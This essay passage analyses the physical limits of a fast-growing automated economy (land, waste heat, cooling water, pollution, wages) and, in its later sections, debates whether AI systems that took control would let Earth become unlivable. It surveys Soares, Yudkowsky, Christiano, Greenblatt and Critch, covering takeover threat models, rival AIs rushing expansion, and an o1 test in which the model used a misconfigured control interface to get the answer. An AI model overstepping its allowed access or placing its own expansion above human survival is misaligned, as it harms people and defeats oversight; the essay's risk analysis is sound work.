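At a sunny site Binder's plastic film delivers 40 watts per square metre, so 1 PW takes at least 25 million square kilometres, a sixth of all land and roughly the area of North America. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* gives the energy needed to make the panels as 0.102 megajoules per watt if people use the power on the spot, and 0.154 megajoules if batteries store some of it for the night and lines carry it 1,000 kilometres. The second figure is higher because extra panels are needed to make up for losses, chiefly in batteries that return about 55% of the energy put into them. A petawatt available day and night would therefore take about 38 million square kilometres, a quarter of all land.

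Today's solar farms need far more land. Bolinger and Bolinger (2022), in *Land Requirements for Utility-Scale PV*, used satellite images to outline 736 American plants, 92% of the large ones that opened between 2007 and 2019. The median plant from 2019 produced 0.97 to 1.10 gigawatt-hours a year per hectare, which is 11 to 12.6 watts per square metre. At that rate, one petawatt would take 80 to 90 million square kilometres, more than half of all land. Much of the difference from Binder's design comes from the gaps left between rows of panels so that they don't shade one another. The panels cover only 25 to 50% of the outlined area.

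The UN Food and Agriculture Organization's *Land statistics 2001–2023* (2025) reports 48 million square kilometres of farmland, 16 million of it cropland and 32 million pasture. Forests cover another 40 million. Our World in Data's *Half of the world's habitable land is used for agriculture* (2024) puts deserts and other barren ground at 14% of the land, or about 21 million square kilometres.

If builders used barren land first, Binder's film would cover all of it at about 0.8 PW. After that, each new panel would displace pasture, crops or forest. If builders spared the forests, they would displace the last farm at about 2.8 PW. Storage and transmission losses lower these figures to roughly 0.5 and 1.8 PW. An economy that doubled every year would go from covering all the barren land to displacing the last farm in under two years.

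The film turns about a fifth of the sunlight into electricity, so it adds about 1.25 watts of heat per watt of electricity in bright desert and 0.75 on farmland. The extra heat would reach around 1 PW once film covered the deserts and 2.5 PW once it had also replaced the farms. Heat would start to exceed the survival limit in the hottest regions at about 2 PW, though the oceans would delay that by some years. People would therefore lose much of their farmland before the heat became deadly anywhere. Covering every continent would yield only 6 PW of electricity and less than 8 PW of heat, so film on land could hardly produce the 10 PW of heat that would end human life.

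People could lose much of today's farmland without starving. Livestock takes up 80% of farmland but supplies only 17% of the world's calories, according to Our World in Data. Crops that people eat directly take up 16%, or about 8 million square kilometres. Replacing the calories from animal products would raise that to 9 or 10 million, though people would also need other sources of protein. An economy could spare this much cropland and still get about 2 PW by covering deserts and pastures with solar panels.

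Farms have also been getting more from their land. FAO reports that the value of output per hectare rose by more than 60% between 2001 and 2023, while cropland per person fell from 0.24 to 0.19 hectares. But Down To Earth's *Expanding agricultural area no longer viable* describes another report, in which FAO found that the world will need about 50% more food, feed and fibre by 2050 than in 2012 and can't get it by clearing new land.

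Food could also be made using electricity. Companies already grow small amounts of protein from bacteria that feed on hydrogen. A person needs about 100 watts of food energy, so at 10% efficiency, feeding one person would take 1 kilowatt of electricity. Feeding all eight billion people would take about 8 TW, less than 1% of a 1 PW economy's power.

Panels could float on the sea as well. Covering a quarter of the ocean would yield up to 3.6 PW with almost no extra heat. Waves and salt would make this expensive, and the shade would starve the plankton that fish depend on.

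A solar economy would therefore face a physical limit on land, but people would go hungry only if nobody reserved enough cropland for them or made food some other way.

### Why fission and fusion need little land

van Zalk and Behrens (2018), in *The spatial extent of renewable and non-renewable power generation*, reviewed 177 published estimates of how much electricity nine kinds of energy source produce per square metre. van Zalk and Behrens found that non-renewable sources produce about a thousand times as much as renewable ones. Solar does best among the renewables, so its own gap is smaller. Kashiwazaki-Kariwa in Japan, one of the world's largest nuclear stations, can generate about 8 GW on 4.2 square kilometres, or nearly 2,000 watts per square metre. That is around 160 times the output of a solar farm.

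Stations that compact would need only about 1.7 million square kilometres to release 10 PW of heat, a little over 1% of the land. The factories would need more. A large steelworks makes roughly a million tonnes a year on each square kilometre and uses about 20 gigajoules per tonne, or some 600 watts per square metre. If the whole economy used power that densely, the 3.3 PW of electricity from those stations could supply another 5 or 6 million square kilometres of it, and the stations and the economy they powered would together fit inside the Sahara.

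Industry releasing ten petawatts of heat could not stay within the Sahara. Over the whole desert, the heat would average about 1,100 watts per square metre day and night, as strong as the midday sun. Machines would have to spread out further to keep cool, and they might take over farmland. But by then the economy would be close to the heat limit anyway.

### Cooling water

Power stations and factories often shed heat by evaporating water because this method is cheap. Each kilogram of water evaporated removes about 2.4 megajoules. Shedding 100 TW this way would use about 42,000 tonnes of water a second, or 1,300 cubic kilometres a year.

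People consume very roughly 1,500 to 2,500 cubic kilometres of fresh water a year, counting only what doesn't flow back into rivers and aquifers. Most of it goes to irrigation. Down To Earth puts farming's share of freshwater use at 72%. Cooling 100 TW by evaporation would add at least half as much again to current consumption. At 1 PW, cooling would evaporate 13,000 cubic kilometres a year, about a third of what the world's rivers carry to the sea and about as much as people could practically capture from them. A fission or fusion economy cooled only with river water would therefore run out of water it could capture at about half the power at which heat turns deadly in the hottest regions, and farms would lose their irrigation well before that.

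Evaporated water falls again as rain after about ten days, but much of it would land in the sea or on other people's fields.

The economy could get around this limit in two ways. The first is to cool with seawater. Removing 1 PW of heat with water that warms by 10 °C would take a flow of 25 million cubic metres a second, close to that of the Gulf Stream off Florida. Lifting the water 10 metres would use only about 0.25% as much energy as the heat it removed, so the pumping is feasible, but discharging warm water on this scale would ruin coastal fisheries.

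The other is dry cooling, in which fans blow air over pipes. The Matimba power station in a dry part of South Africa has cooled nearly 4 GW of generating capacity this way since around 1990, which reduces its output by a few per cent. Binder's solar design also uses dry cooling. Each battery has a steel dry cooler, which accounts for about a tenth of the energy it takes to make the battery. The panels lose their heat straight to the air and need water only for washing.

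Drinking water would be the last thing to run short. Desalinating seawater takes about 3.5 kilowatt-hours per cubic metre, so replacing all the fresh water people now withdraw, some 4,000 cubic kilometres a year, would take less than 2 TW. Local shortages are more likely. The first machines on a river would probably use its water for cooling, because that costs less than fans, and farmers downstream would run short in the first dry summer.

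### Would the oxygen run out?

Wentworth listed the removal of oxygen among the possible side effects of AI, and burning fuel does consume oxygen. The air holds about 1.2 million billion tonnes of it. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* lists fossil reserves containing 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon and total resources containing at least 7,500 billion tonnes. Burning the reserves would use about 0.3% of the oxygen, and burning all the listed resources would use a little over 2%. For a person at sea level, the larger loss would be like moving 180 metres uphill.

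The carbon dioxide would be a catastrophe long before then. If all of it stayed in the air, its concentration would reach about nine times today's level.

Rusting would use even less oxygen. The solar power system that Binder describes for covering all land contains 164 billion tonnes of iron. If all of it rusted, it would take up less than a hundredth of a per cent of the oxygen in the air.

Removing enough oxygen from the air to kill people would take a deliberate project. Removing half would leave sea level with roughly the oxygen pressure of La Rinconada, Peru, the highest permanent town in the world at about 5,100 metres. The obvious place to put the oxygen is iron-bearing rock. About a tenth of basalt, the most common volcanic rock, is a form of iron that can take up more oxygen. Binding half the oxygen in the air would mean crushing a layer of basalt 120 metres thick over all the land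 on Earth. At 20 kilowatt-hours per tonne, the crushing alone would use all the energy a 10 PW economy produced for about twelve years.

An engineer trying to stop rust would use paint or fill the building with nitrogen. So the oxygen example fits only a system with a strong reason to change the whole atmosphere. Ordinary industrial growth, however fast, would not do that by accident.

### Poisons and mine waste

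Air pollution already contributes to an estimated 7 to 8 million early deaths a year, including those from household cooking smoke. An economy that no longer burned fuel would avoid most of these deaths, but its mines, smelters and chemical works would still pollute.

How fast the harm grows as output rises depends on how quickly factories cut their emissions per unit. American emissions of the six most common air pollutants have fallen by nearly 80% since 1970, while the economy has more than tripled, so emissions per unit of output have halved about four times in half a century. To keep total pollution constant, an economy that doubled every year would have to halve its emissions per unit every year, some twelve times as fast as the United States did. By the time it reached 1 PW, it would need to have cut them by 98%.

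Machines would also have less reason to clean up than Americans did, because smoke mostly doesn't harm them. Chip factories need extremely clean air and water, but they can filter their own supply and leave the rest dirty.

In Binder's solar design, about two-thirds of the film's weight is plastic, and the film has to be replaced every year. Keeping 1 PW running would take at least 1.7 billion tonnes of plastic a year, about four times what the world makes now. Old film would blow around if nobody collected it.

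The light-absorbing layer contains lead. The 1 PW system needs 61 million tonnes of it, or about 1.6 grams per square metre of panel. If that much leaked into the top 10 centimetres of soil every year, the soil would pass 200 milligrams per kilogram, the level at which American regulators start to worry about children playing in it, after about fourteen years. But known lead reserves are 95 million tonnes, so the system would run out in its second year unless it recovered nearly all of its lead. This scarcity would protect people to some extent by giving whoever runs the panels a reason to collect them, but it would not protect people from waste that nobody wants to recover.

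Mine waste would do most of its harm near the mines. Copper mines dig up about 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of metal, so the 884 million tonnes of copper in a 1 PW system would leave nearly 180 billion tonnes of rock, as much as copper mining now produces in 38 years. That is very little when spread over the planet, but around the mines, sulphur minerals in the rock make rainwater acidic, and dams that hold mine sludge sometimes burst. A dam burst at Brumadinho in Brazil killed about 270 people in 2019.

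A fission economy would leave worse waste. At 1 PW of heat, reactors would produce about 380,000 tonnes a year of fission products, the intensely radioactive remains of split atoms. That is over twenty times as much as all power reactors in history have made. Engineers know how to contain this waste, but they would have to do so without fail at a scale nobody has tried.

The World3 simulations behind *The Limits to Growth* suggest why pollution might matter more in a richer economy. In the standard run, as Guliyeva and colleagues summarise it, industry collapses because resources run down. With twice the resources, industry grows further and pollution causes the collapse. A 2024 recalibration against real data falls between the two runs, with depletion again causing the collapse. An economy with fusion and cheap robots looks more like the run with doubled resources. But World3 combines all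 pollutants into a single quantity, so it can't show which one would cause the damage, and I would not estimate the level of power use at which pollution would become the limit.

 The other limits can be put in rough order.

| Limit | Solar economy (electricity) | Fission or fusion economy (heat) | Way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barren land is full | 0.5 to 0.8 PW | Not before the heat limit | Panels at sea |
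| River water runs short | Hardly at all | About 1 PW, if all cooling evaporates fresh water | Seawater or dry cooling |
| Hottest regions become deadly | 1.4 to 2.1 PW | About 2 PW | Moving away, air conditioning |
| All farmland is gone, with forests spared | 1.8 to 2.8 PW | Not before the heat limit | Reserving cropland, food from electricity |
| Few places remain habitable | Out of reach on land | About 10 PW | Artificial cooling |
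| Oxygen runs short | Never by accident | Never by accident | None needed |

### Being outbid for food

People can go hungry even when there is enough food. The Bengal famine of 1943 killed two to three million people, though the economist Amartya Sen calculated that the food supply was only slightly below normal. Wartime spending had pushed the price of rice beyond what rural labourers could afford. FAO's *The State of Food and Agriculture 2025* reports that 2.3 billion people were moderately or severely food insecure in 2023, even though the world grows enough food for everyone.

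An industrial explosion could produce a similar squeeze in its first years. Binder expects investors to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, which would raise the prices of physical goods at first. He thinks more people might take factory jobs during the boom, and their wages would probably rise. People outside the boom would face the higher prices without earning more.

Later the robots would compete with the workers too, and employers wouldn't pay a person much more than a robot costs for the same job. Binder's $30,000 robot, working around the clock for three years, costs a little over a dollar an hour, plus perhaps ten cents for electricity. Someone who worked 2,400 hours a year at that rate would earn about $3,000, and less as robots got cheaper.

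Meanwhile the rent on farmland could rise. A solar company can afford to pay a yearly rent of up to

R = pE − C

for a hectare, where E is the electricity it yields in a year, p the price of electricity and C the yearly cost of the panels. Binder's film would yield about 3.5 gigawatt-hours, worth $35,000 at one cent per kilowatt-hour. Farming produces almost $900 per hectare, by FAO's figures. Solar companies don't buy up all the farms today because panels are still expensive and empty land is cheap. No company will pay much for a wheat field while there is desert to be had. Once the deserts were full, farmers would have to match what the panels could earn. Bolinger and Bolinger already expect land to get dearer as solar spreads, while the other parts get cheaper.

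The mismatch doesn't depend much on prices. Feeding one person without animal products takes about a tenth of a hectare. Covered in solar film, the same plot would yield 40 kilowatts, enough to run 40 robots at a kilowatt each. Even after allowing for the cost of the robots, one person's labour could not pay the rent on land that could power 40 workers. Food made from electricity makes the gap much smaller, since it needs only about 1 kilowatt per person. But a person working eight hours a day still earns only about a third as much as a robot running day and night on the same kilowatt.

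Binder mentions that Leontief expected machines to replace human workers as they had replaced horses. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. Around a quarter of the country's harvested cropland had grown their feed, and farmers put that land to other uses. Eating less would not have kept horses in work, because below a certain ration they could not work at all.

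Unlike horses, many people own land, houses or shares, and the boom that pushed down their wages would push up the value of that property. Making food for everybody with electricity would take less than 1% of the power in a 1 PW economy, so a very small tax could pay for it. The people at risk are those who live on wages alone in countries that would not tax the machines to support them, and anyone whose property a government or an AI system stopped respecting. Binder worries about the first group too. Rulers who live off oil can already ignore their people, and he thinks full automation could put every government in that position.

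The economy in Binder's calculation mostly makes machinery, materials, energy and factories, and sells them to other machine owners. If consumers had less to spend, its growth would therefore be less likely to stall than that of an economy making consumer goods. A reader commenting on *AI Industrial Takeoff Part 1*, another version of Binder's work, had asked whether consumers could afford the products if incomes from jobs fell while AI's demand for energy and raw materials rose.

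This squeeze could come very early. About 3.5 billion people work worldwide. The same number of robots, each drawing a kilowatt, would use 3.5 TW, less than a fifth of today's energy use. Wages could therefore collapse while the deserts were still mostly empty and waste heat had added almost no further warming.

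## Would AI systems in control stop before Earth became unlivable?

Neither waste heat nor the loss of farmland would threaten human survival if whoever ran the economy stopped expanding it on Earth in time. An economy held at 1 PW would use fifty times as much energy as today's and would eventually warm the planet by about 1.5 K. A government that answered to its citizens would have good reason to stop near that level. AI systems that had taken control from people might not have such a reason, and those who expect them to continue expanding usually rely on the argument from indifference.

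### The argument from indifference

The alignment researcher Nate Soares set out this argument in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). It is about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. Spelled out, it needs four premises:

1. The AI systems have enough power that people cannot stop them.
2. More energy and material would always help them reach their goals, so no amount is enough.
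3. They place no value on human survival, either for its own sake or as a means to something else.
4. If they take all the energy and material they can use, Earth becomes unlivable.

If all four hold, people die even though nobody wants them dead. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares said that when such systems use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". In Wentworth's version, the AI system may never think about people, while Soares's argument applies even if the system foresees every death.

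Soares supported the premise about Earth with two examples. The first was that an AI system could burn plants and animals for energy. From memory, he estimated that living matter holds about ten times as much energy per square metre as sunlight delivers in a day. That is roughly right for average land, but all the living matter on Earth holds only about 2 × 10^22 joules, which a 10 PW economy would use in a little over three weeks. Soares would answer that an indifferent system would still take that energy, as long as collecting it used less energy than it yielded. His second example was a Dyson sphere, a shell of solar collectors around the Sun, which would leave Earth to freeze.

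Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, commented under the post that a climate wrecked by the by-products of fast industrial growth was more important and more plausible than the Dyson sphere. The heat budget supports this view, since Earth becomes unlivable at about 10 PW of waste heat, less than a thirty-billionth of the Sun's output. AI systems growing on Earth would reach that point long before they could enclose the Sun.

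The premise that no amount is enough is less obvious, because an AI system might want only one well-run factory. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk since the early 2000s, responded to this objection in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024). He wrote that if OpenAI built a system that escaped to the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. AI companies want systems that solve hard problems, and he thinks training on hard problems produces persistence. His example was a hacking exercise OpenAI used to test its o1 model, in which a fault kept the target program from starting. The model searched the network, found a badly configured control interface, and used it to start a new copy of the target that printed the answer.

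That episode is good evidence that training can make a model persistent at a task, but much weaker evidence that a model would want unlimited energy, since o1 stopped once it had the answer. Yudkowsky's point about replacement applies only while companies are choosing which systems to build. After a takeover, the outcome depends on whether any of the systems in control wants to keep growing, and whether the others would stop it. Yudkowsky adds that even a lazy system might build helpers that are not lazy, to save itself work.

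People might also survive because they were useful. Soares thinks trade would protect them only until an AI system could turn the same matter into a better trading partner. Yudkowsky considers Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, under which two countries both gain from trade even if one is worse at making everything. The law assumes that both countries continue to exist. It did not protect horses, whose work was often worth less than the cost of their hay once cars arrived.

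Soares had another reason, unrelated to resources, to expect AI systems to kill people. People who had built one superintelligence could build another, and killing them might be easier than watching them forever. One commenter replied that several superintelligent guards for every person would use few resources compared with feeding that person. This seems right for AI systems that are already secure, but guards would take a much larger share of the resources of a newly established system with few robots.

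### What restraint would cost

Christiano's main reply was to the premise that AI systems would place no value on people. He first estimated what an AI system would give up by sparing them. He guessed that killing everyone would give it between a billionth and a trillionth more resources, and that keeping Earth livable would slow its growth by "more like a month than a year".

The step from a month to a billionth comes from the size of the universe. Space is expanding and carries distant galaxies out of reach. A ship that left today at nearly the speed of light could eventually reach matter that is now up to about 16.5 billion light years away. If it left a year later, that distance would be one light year shorter. The volume within reach depends on the cube of the distance, so the share lost is

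3 × 1/(16.5 billion) ≈ 1 in 5.5 billion

A month's delay reduces what ships can reach by about 1 part in 66 billion, which is within Christiano's range. Slower ships would lose the same share, because the distance they can reach and the distance they lose each year both shrink in proportion to their speed.

Christiano's guess of a month's delay may be too short. Suppose the AI systems held industry on Earth at 1 PW and built everything else in space. Going from 1 to 10 PW takes 3.3 doublings. If a doubling took two weeks on Earth and three weeks in space, restraint would delay them by 3.3 weeks, close to his guess. If it took one year on Earth and two in space, the delay would be 3.3 years. Even then they would lose only about 1 part in 1.7 billion of everything within reach, so his conclusion would hold with much slower growth than he had in mind.

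This argument does not hold for every goal. A system that cared only about what factories on Earth produced would give up 90% of its possible output by stopping at 1 PW instead of 10 PW. Christiano allows for this when he mentions AI systems that might want to turn Earth in particular into a giant data centre.

If keeping Earth livable would take as few resources as Christiano thinks, AI systems that cared even very slightly about people would do it. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. Christiano argued that most human societies would spend far more than that on helping aliens, treating fictional characters well, or respecting gods they are fairly sure do not exist. He could not think of a plausible model of an AI system's mind that would justify being confident it would care less than that about people.

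Yudkowsky thinks AI systems might not spare Earth even if doing so took only a tiny share of their resources. Earth intercepts about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's light, so an AI system that left a gap for it in a Dyson sphere would give up that share of the light. The same share of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is about $77, and Arnault will not send a stranger $77 just because he can afford it. He would spend it on something he wanted. Yudkowsky adds that everyone's bodies together run on about 800 GW, so an AI system that cared about people could keep them alive even if the solar system were small. Whether people survive then depends on whether the AI system cares about them, which we can't infer from the size of the universe.

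Christiano and Yudkowsky both call slight concern the crux of this question, but they disagree about how likely AI systems are to have it.

Slight concern for people could also take two forms. An AI system might give up a fixed share of its resources, as some people donate a fixed share of their income, so the amount would grow as it got richer. Or it might give up no more than a fixed amount, however rich it became. A system of the first kind that set aside a billionth of its resources for human survival could delay for a month and stay well within that share. A system of the second kind would weigh human survival against what it could do with the lost resources. Roughly 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so a month's delay would lose it about a third of a galaxy, or billions of stars. It might prefer a world with people to the same world without them and still choose the extra stars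 over human survival.

### Would AI systems care even slightly?

Soares thinks that making an AI system care slightly about people, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. In his reply to Christiano, he conceded it was moderately likely that an AI system would care a little about something resembling people. But he expected such a system to build an improved imitation of humanity, which he would not count as sparing us. He compared it to human conservationists, who might well end the suffering of wild animals if they could, and would then have preserved a different nature from the one they set out to protect.

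Yudkowsky and Soares developed this reply in the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). On the page *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, they argue that giving an AI system some human values is different from giving it all of them at a low weight. A system with every human value except the love of novelty might repeat the same best day forever. They add that a system with a faint preference for "free people getting what they want" might grant every wish until somebody wished for the end of the world, or might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the tiny worms that outnumber every other animal. They offer these as illustrations, not predictions.

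These examples make a good case that slight concern is unlikely to produce a future people would choose, but a weaker case that Earth would become unlivable. Leaving people alone is simpler than giving them what they want, and people are still alive in most of the bad outcomes on the list. One commenter on Soares's post suggested that AI systems trained on human writing might learn to respect the boundaries of any existing beings, without being fond of humans in particular. Such a system would have no wish to create people, but it would not heat the planet beyond what existing people could survive. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* likewise predicts that slight goodwill would leave people alive, with a good standard of living but no control over the future.

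Today's language models mostly behave as though they care about people. When a commenter raised this with Soares, he answered that a model can predict how a caring person would sound without caring itself. The commenter replied that after training models to predict text, companies train them further by rewarding helpful answers. This further training does change how the models behave, but neither side can show what it would produce in a system able to run the world economy.

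### Greenblatt's estimates

Ryan Greenblatt gives numerical estimates for these disagreements in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. He calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative. All his figures assume that misaligned AI systems have already seized effectively all power, so they don't estimate how likely such a takeover is.

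For deaths from industrial expansion, his reasoning is close to a formula. Let c be the chance that the AI systems have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, and f the chance that a slight motive fails to save them. The chance that people come through the expansion is then

c(1 − f)

Greenblatt puts c at about 85%. The motive to spare people could come from training, or from the hope that other civilisations would reward the AI systems for doing so. He puts f at about 20%, then lowers it to 15% because some AI systems might care much more than slightly. This makes c × (1 − f) equal to 0.85 × 0.85, or about 72%. He raises this to about 75% to account for AI systems that do not want to expand fast, which leaves a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of people, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

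| Cause, given an AI takeover | Chance that it kills a large share of people | Chance that it kills everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% |
| AI systems that want to kill people or alter them | 8% | 4% |
| The takeover itself, if expansion does not kill everyone | No figure, but a quarter of people die on average | 5% |
| All causes | No figure, but about half of all people die on average | about 25% |

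Industrial expansion is the largest single cause of extinction in his estimate. This category includes both waste heat and AI systems that take living things apart for materials.

The result depends heavily on c. A reader who accepted Greenblatt's framework put the chance of even slight concern at no more than 10 to 15%. Setting c to 12.5% and leaving f unchanged raises the chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of people from about a quarter to nearly 90%. The two disagree about the minds of AI systems that do not exist yet, so measuring heat or growth could not settle the question.

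Greenblatt gives three reasons why slight concern might not be enough.

An impatient AI system might be less willing to stop. A month's delay means a tiny loss only for a system that values resources in the distant future as much as resources now. Suppose a system instead valued everything 2% less for each year it had to wait, a modest rate by human standards. It would then lose about 0.17% of everything it cared about by waiting a month, or 1 part in 600. That is a hundred million times the loss to a patient system. Greenblatt points out that impatient systems would also have less to gain from a takeover and would be more willing to accept a deal with people.

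A system may also never act on a very small preference. People and organisations rarely do things that matter a billionth as much to them as their main business, even when those things are cheap, because somebody has to notice and arrange them. Greenblatt thinks AI systems managing a huge industrial expansion might do better at this, and that they are unlikely to want people to live but fail to arrange it.

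The remaining exception is rivalry between AI systems.

### Shelters on a ruined Earth

AI systems that cared slightly about people might also save them without preserving the places where they live. Greenblatt writes that AI systems could boil the oceans and destroy the living world while keeping people alive in a shelter. He estimates that preserving Earth would take the most resources, though probably less than a billionth of what the AI systems could eventually reach. Sheltering people would take less, and scanning their brains to run them as software could take a trillionth or so.

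Based on the growth figures, sheltering Earth's people would probably delay economic growth far less than preserving the planet would. Everyone alive today uses 20 TW in total, which is 0.2% of a 10 PW economy. If AI systems supplied that much power to shelters, an economy that doubled every year would fall about one day behind. Building the shelters would add some delay, but holding industry on Earth to 1 PW could set the same economy back by years. An AI system that cared slightly about human lives and not at all about forests or open air would therefore choose shelters.

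People in the shelters would depend completely on the AI systems for air, food and cooling. Greenblatt's estimates count them as survivors, so a low estimated chance of human extinction is compatible with a high chance that waste heat makes the surface unlivable.

### Rivals who cannot afford to wait

Christiano thinks rivalry is the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. If several AI systems are fighting, or expect to, each may have to grow as fast as it can, because a few days' delay can decide which of them gets the resources, even though it makes almost no difference to the total.

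The advantage is larger when growth is faster. A competitor with a three-day lead is 0.6% larger than its rival if the economy doubles every year, and 23% larger if it doubles every ten days. A rival a month behind would be 6% smaller in the first case and an eighth of the size in the second.

Suppose two equal AI systems will divide everything within reach, and each values human survival as much as a share w of that total. If both hold back industrial growth or both rush it, each gets half. If only one rushes, it gets 90%. People survive only if both hold back. If its rival holds back, a system gets a value of 0.5 + w by holding back too and 0.9 by rushing, so it holds back only if w is more than 0.4. If its rival rushes, people die either way, and holding back would only cut the system's own share from half to a tenth. A system willing to give up a third of everything within reach to save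 humanity would therefore rush whatever its rival did.

If the two could make an unbreakable agreement, both would be better off holding back as soon as w exceeded the loss from delay, around a billionth. Rivalry therefore makes a large difference only when AI systems cannot trust one another's promises. They might be good at establishing trust, for example by letting each other inspect their code, but nobody knows. The 90% is also an assumption, and is more realistic if growth is very fast or a small lead decides a war.

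Soares does not expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI system could quickly gain a decisive advantage. That would remove the pressure to rush, but the outcome would then depend on one system's preferences. Agreement between several systems would not necessarily protect people either. A commenter on his post pointed out that the AI systems could divide the universe among themselves and forget to include humanity.

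### Growth that nobody chooses

Rivalry can have the same effect without war or takeover. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch describes an economy that gradually slips out of human control through individual business decisions.

In Critch's story, several companies sell software that can manage a business. Firms that use it outcompete those that do not, until software and robots have replaced nearly all the staff, who leave with generous retirement packages. The automated firms in mining, construction, utilities and manufacturing trade mostly with one another, and eventually need nothing from outside the group. Critch calls them the production web. Each firm roughly aims to maximise production. People get cheap goods, so regulators cannot show in court that consumers have been harmed. By the time everybody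 agrees that the firms' goals conflict with human survival, the firms are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The firms then use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen until nobody can live.

Critch tells several versions of the story. Software replaces the managers first in one and the engineers first in another, but the ending is the same because competition rewards whichever firm automates next. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one walker gets distracted, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Likewise, changing one firm's goals would achieve little if its competitors took over its business.

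The story is fiction and proves nothing about how likely such an outcome is, but it shows that the argument from indifference does not depend on a single AI system having seized power. The story's list of resources is less convincing. Removing the oxygen would take a deliberate project, and firms that ran on solar power would want the farmland for themselves. Waste heat fits the story better because each firm, like Hardin's herdsmen, would bear only a tiny share of the damage it did.

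### Could regulation stop it?

Critch thinks developers could help prevent the outcome in his story by giving every AI system a strong aversion to harming people, and governments could help by reducing the pressure to compete. He thinks both measures are probably necessary.

In one version of the story, governments try to regulate the automated firms by demanding detailed reports from them and their banks. Some countries then loosen their rules to attract the firms, and their economies boom. The stricter countries do the same or lose importance. When people finally ask for a shutdown, governments find that it would mean civil war against the firms and everybody who depends on them.

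Binder doubts that regulation could stop the growth, because of the same kind of competition. Even if the United States and China both gave up automated production, he argues, they would still have to keep every other country from importing or developing the robots. He thinks the temptation would never fade and that someone "would say yes".

A limit on heat would be easier to agree on than a ban on robots, because it would let every country automate and grow fifty-fold before it applied. It would also be easy to check, since a petawatt of nuclear heat would take about 40,000 stations the size of Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, which nobody could hide. A country that broke the limit would suffer first, and its voters would notice. If a petawatt of heat came from the continental United States alone, it would add about 120 W/m2 there, half as much as the sunlight that Earth absorbs on average.

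Governments have limited a shared pollutant before. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they phased out almost all the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. But only a few companies made those chemicals, and substitutes were cheap. A heat limit would be closer to an arms control treaty, because countries would have to stop growing on Earth while each still feared the others. They would also need to sign early. If yearly doublings follow Binder's transition, the world would reach 1 PW about ten years after full automation, when the oceans would still be delaying most of the warming.

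Any such limit works only as long as governments control the machines. People could write it into the goals of AI systems before letting them run the economy, but they would again face the problem of making an AI system care about something and keep caring. If AI systems had already taken over, a treaty between governments would constrain them only if they chose to honour it.

### Would machines need a cool planet?

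AI systems that cared nothing for people might still limit industrial growth if heat damaged their machines. In the scenario in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, however, fusion plants multiply until Earth is too hot for people but still tolerable for factories, according to the blog I'd Rather Be Writing.

Computers can tolerate more heat than people can. People need to keep their skin at about 35 °C or below, whereas data-centre processors usually run at 60 to 90 °C. Aquasar, an experimental computer that IBM and ETH Zurich built in 2010, cooled its chips with water that was already at about 60 °C. Carmakers use chips that work in surroundings of 125 °C or more. NASA has kept simple silicon carbide circuits running at 500 °C for a year, though nobody can yet make powerful processors that way.

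A hotter climate would make machines somewhat harder to cool. An air cooler removes heat in proportion to the difference between the temperature of the machine and that of the air. For a chip held at 85 °C in air at 25 °C, the difference is 60 degrees. Global warming of 12 K would make most places where people now live too hot to survive in, and would warm land by about 18 K. The difference would then fall to 42 degrees, and the cooler would have to be about 40% larger to remove the same heat. On the hottest afternoons, the air in some deserts might approach 70 °C, and machines there might have to slow down.

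Power stations would lose a little output too. The largest share of heat that any engine can turn into work is

1 − Tc/Th

where Th is the absolute temperature of the heat source and Tc that of the surroundings into which it releases its waste heat. For steam at 600 °C and surroundings at 30 °C, this is 65%. If the surroundings warm by 18 K it is 63%, so the station produces about 3% less. Silicon solar panels lose about 0.35% of their output for each degree, or some 6% in all.

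Some equipment is more delicate. Lithium-ion batteries age quickly above about 45 °C, and higher seas and heavier storms would damage ports and coastal factories. But AI systems could cool or move this equipment, and an economy doubling every year could make up a 10% loss of output in under two months. Warming of 3 or 4 K, enough to kill people in the hottest regions, would cut output by about 2%, far too little to slow the growth.

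A runaway greenhouse, which would begin at roughly 12 to 22 PW of waste heat, would eventually make the surface too hot for any machine described here. AI systems that wanted to keep factories on Earth would therefore have a reason of their own to stop below that level. But they could stop at 11 PW, when very few places would remain where people could live without artificial cooling. In an economy that doubled every year, waste heat would rise from 10 to 12 PW in about three months.

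AI systems might not stop even at that limit. The oceans would take thousands of years to boil away at those levels of power, so the systems could run well past the threshold for decades and put up a sunshade later, or leave for space once they no longer needed Earth.
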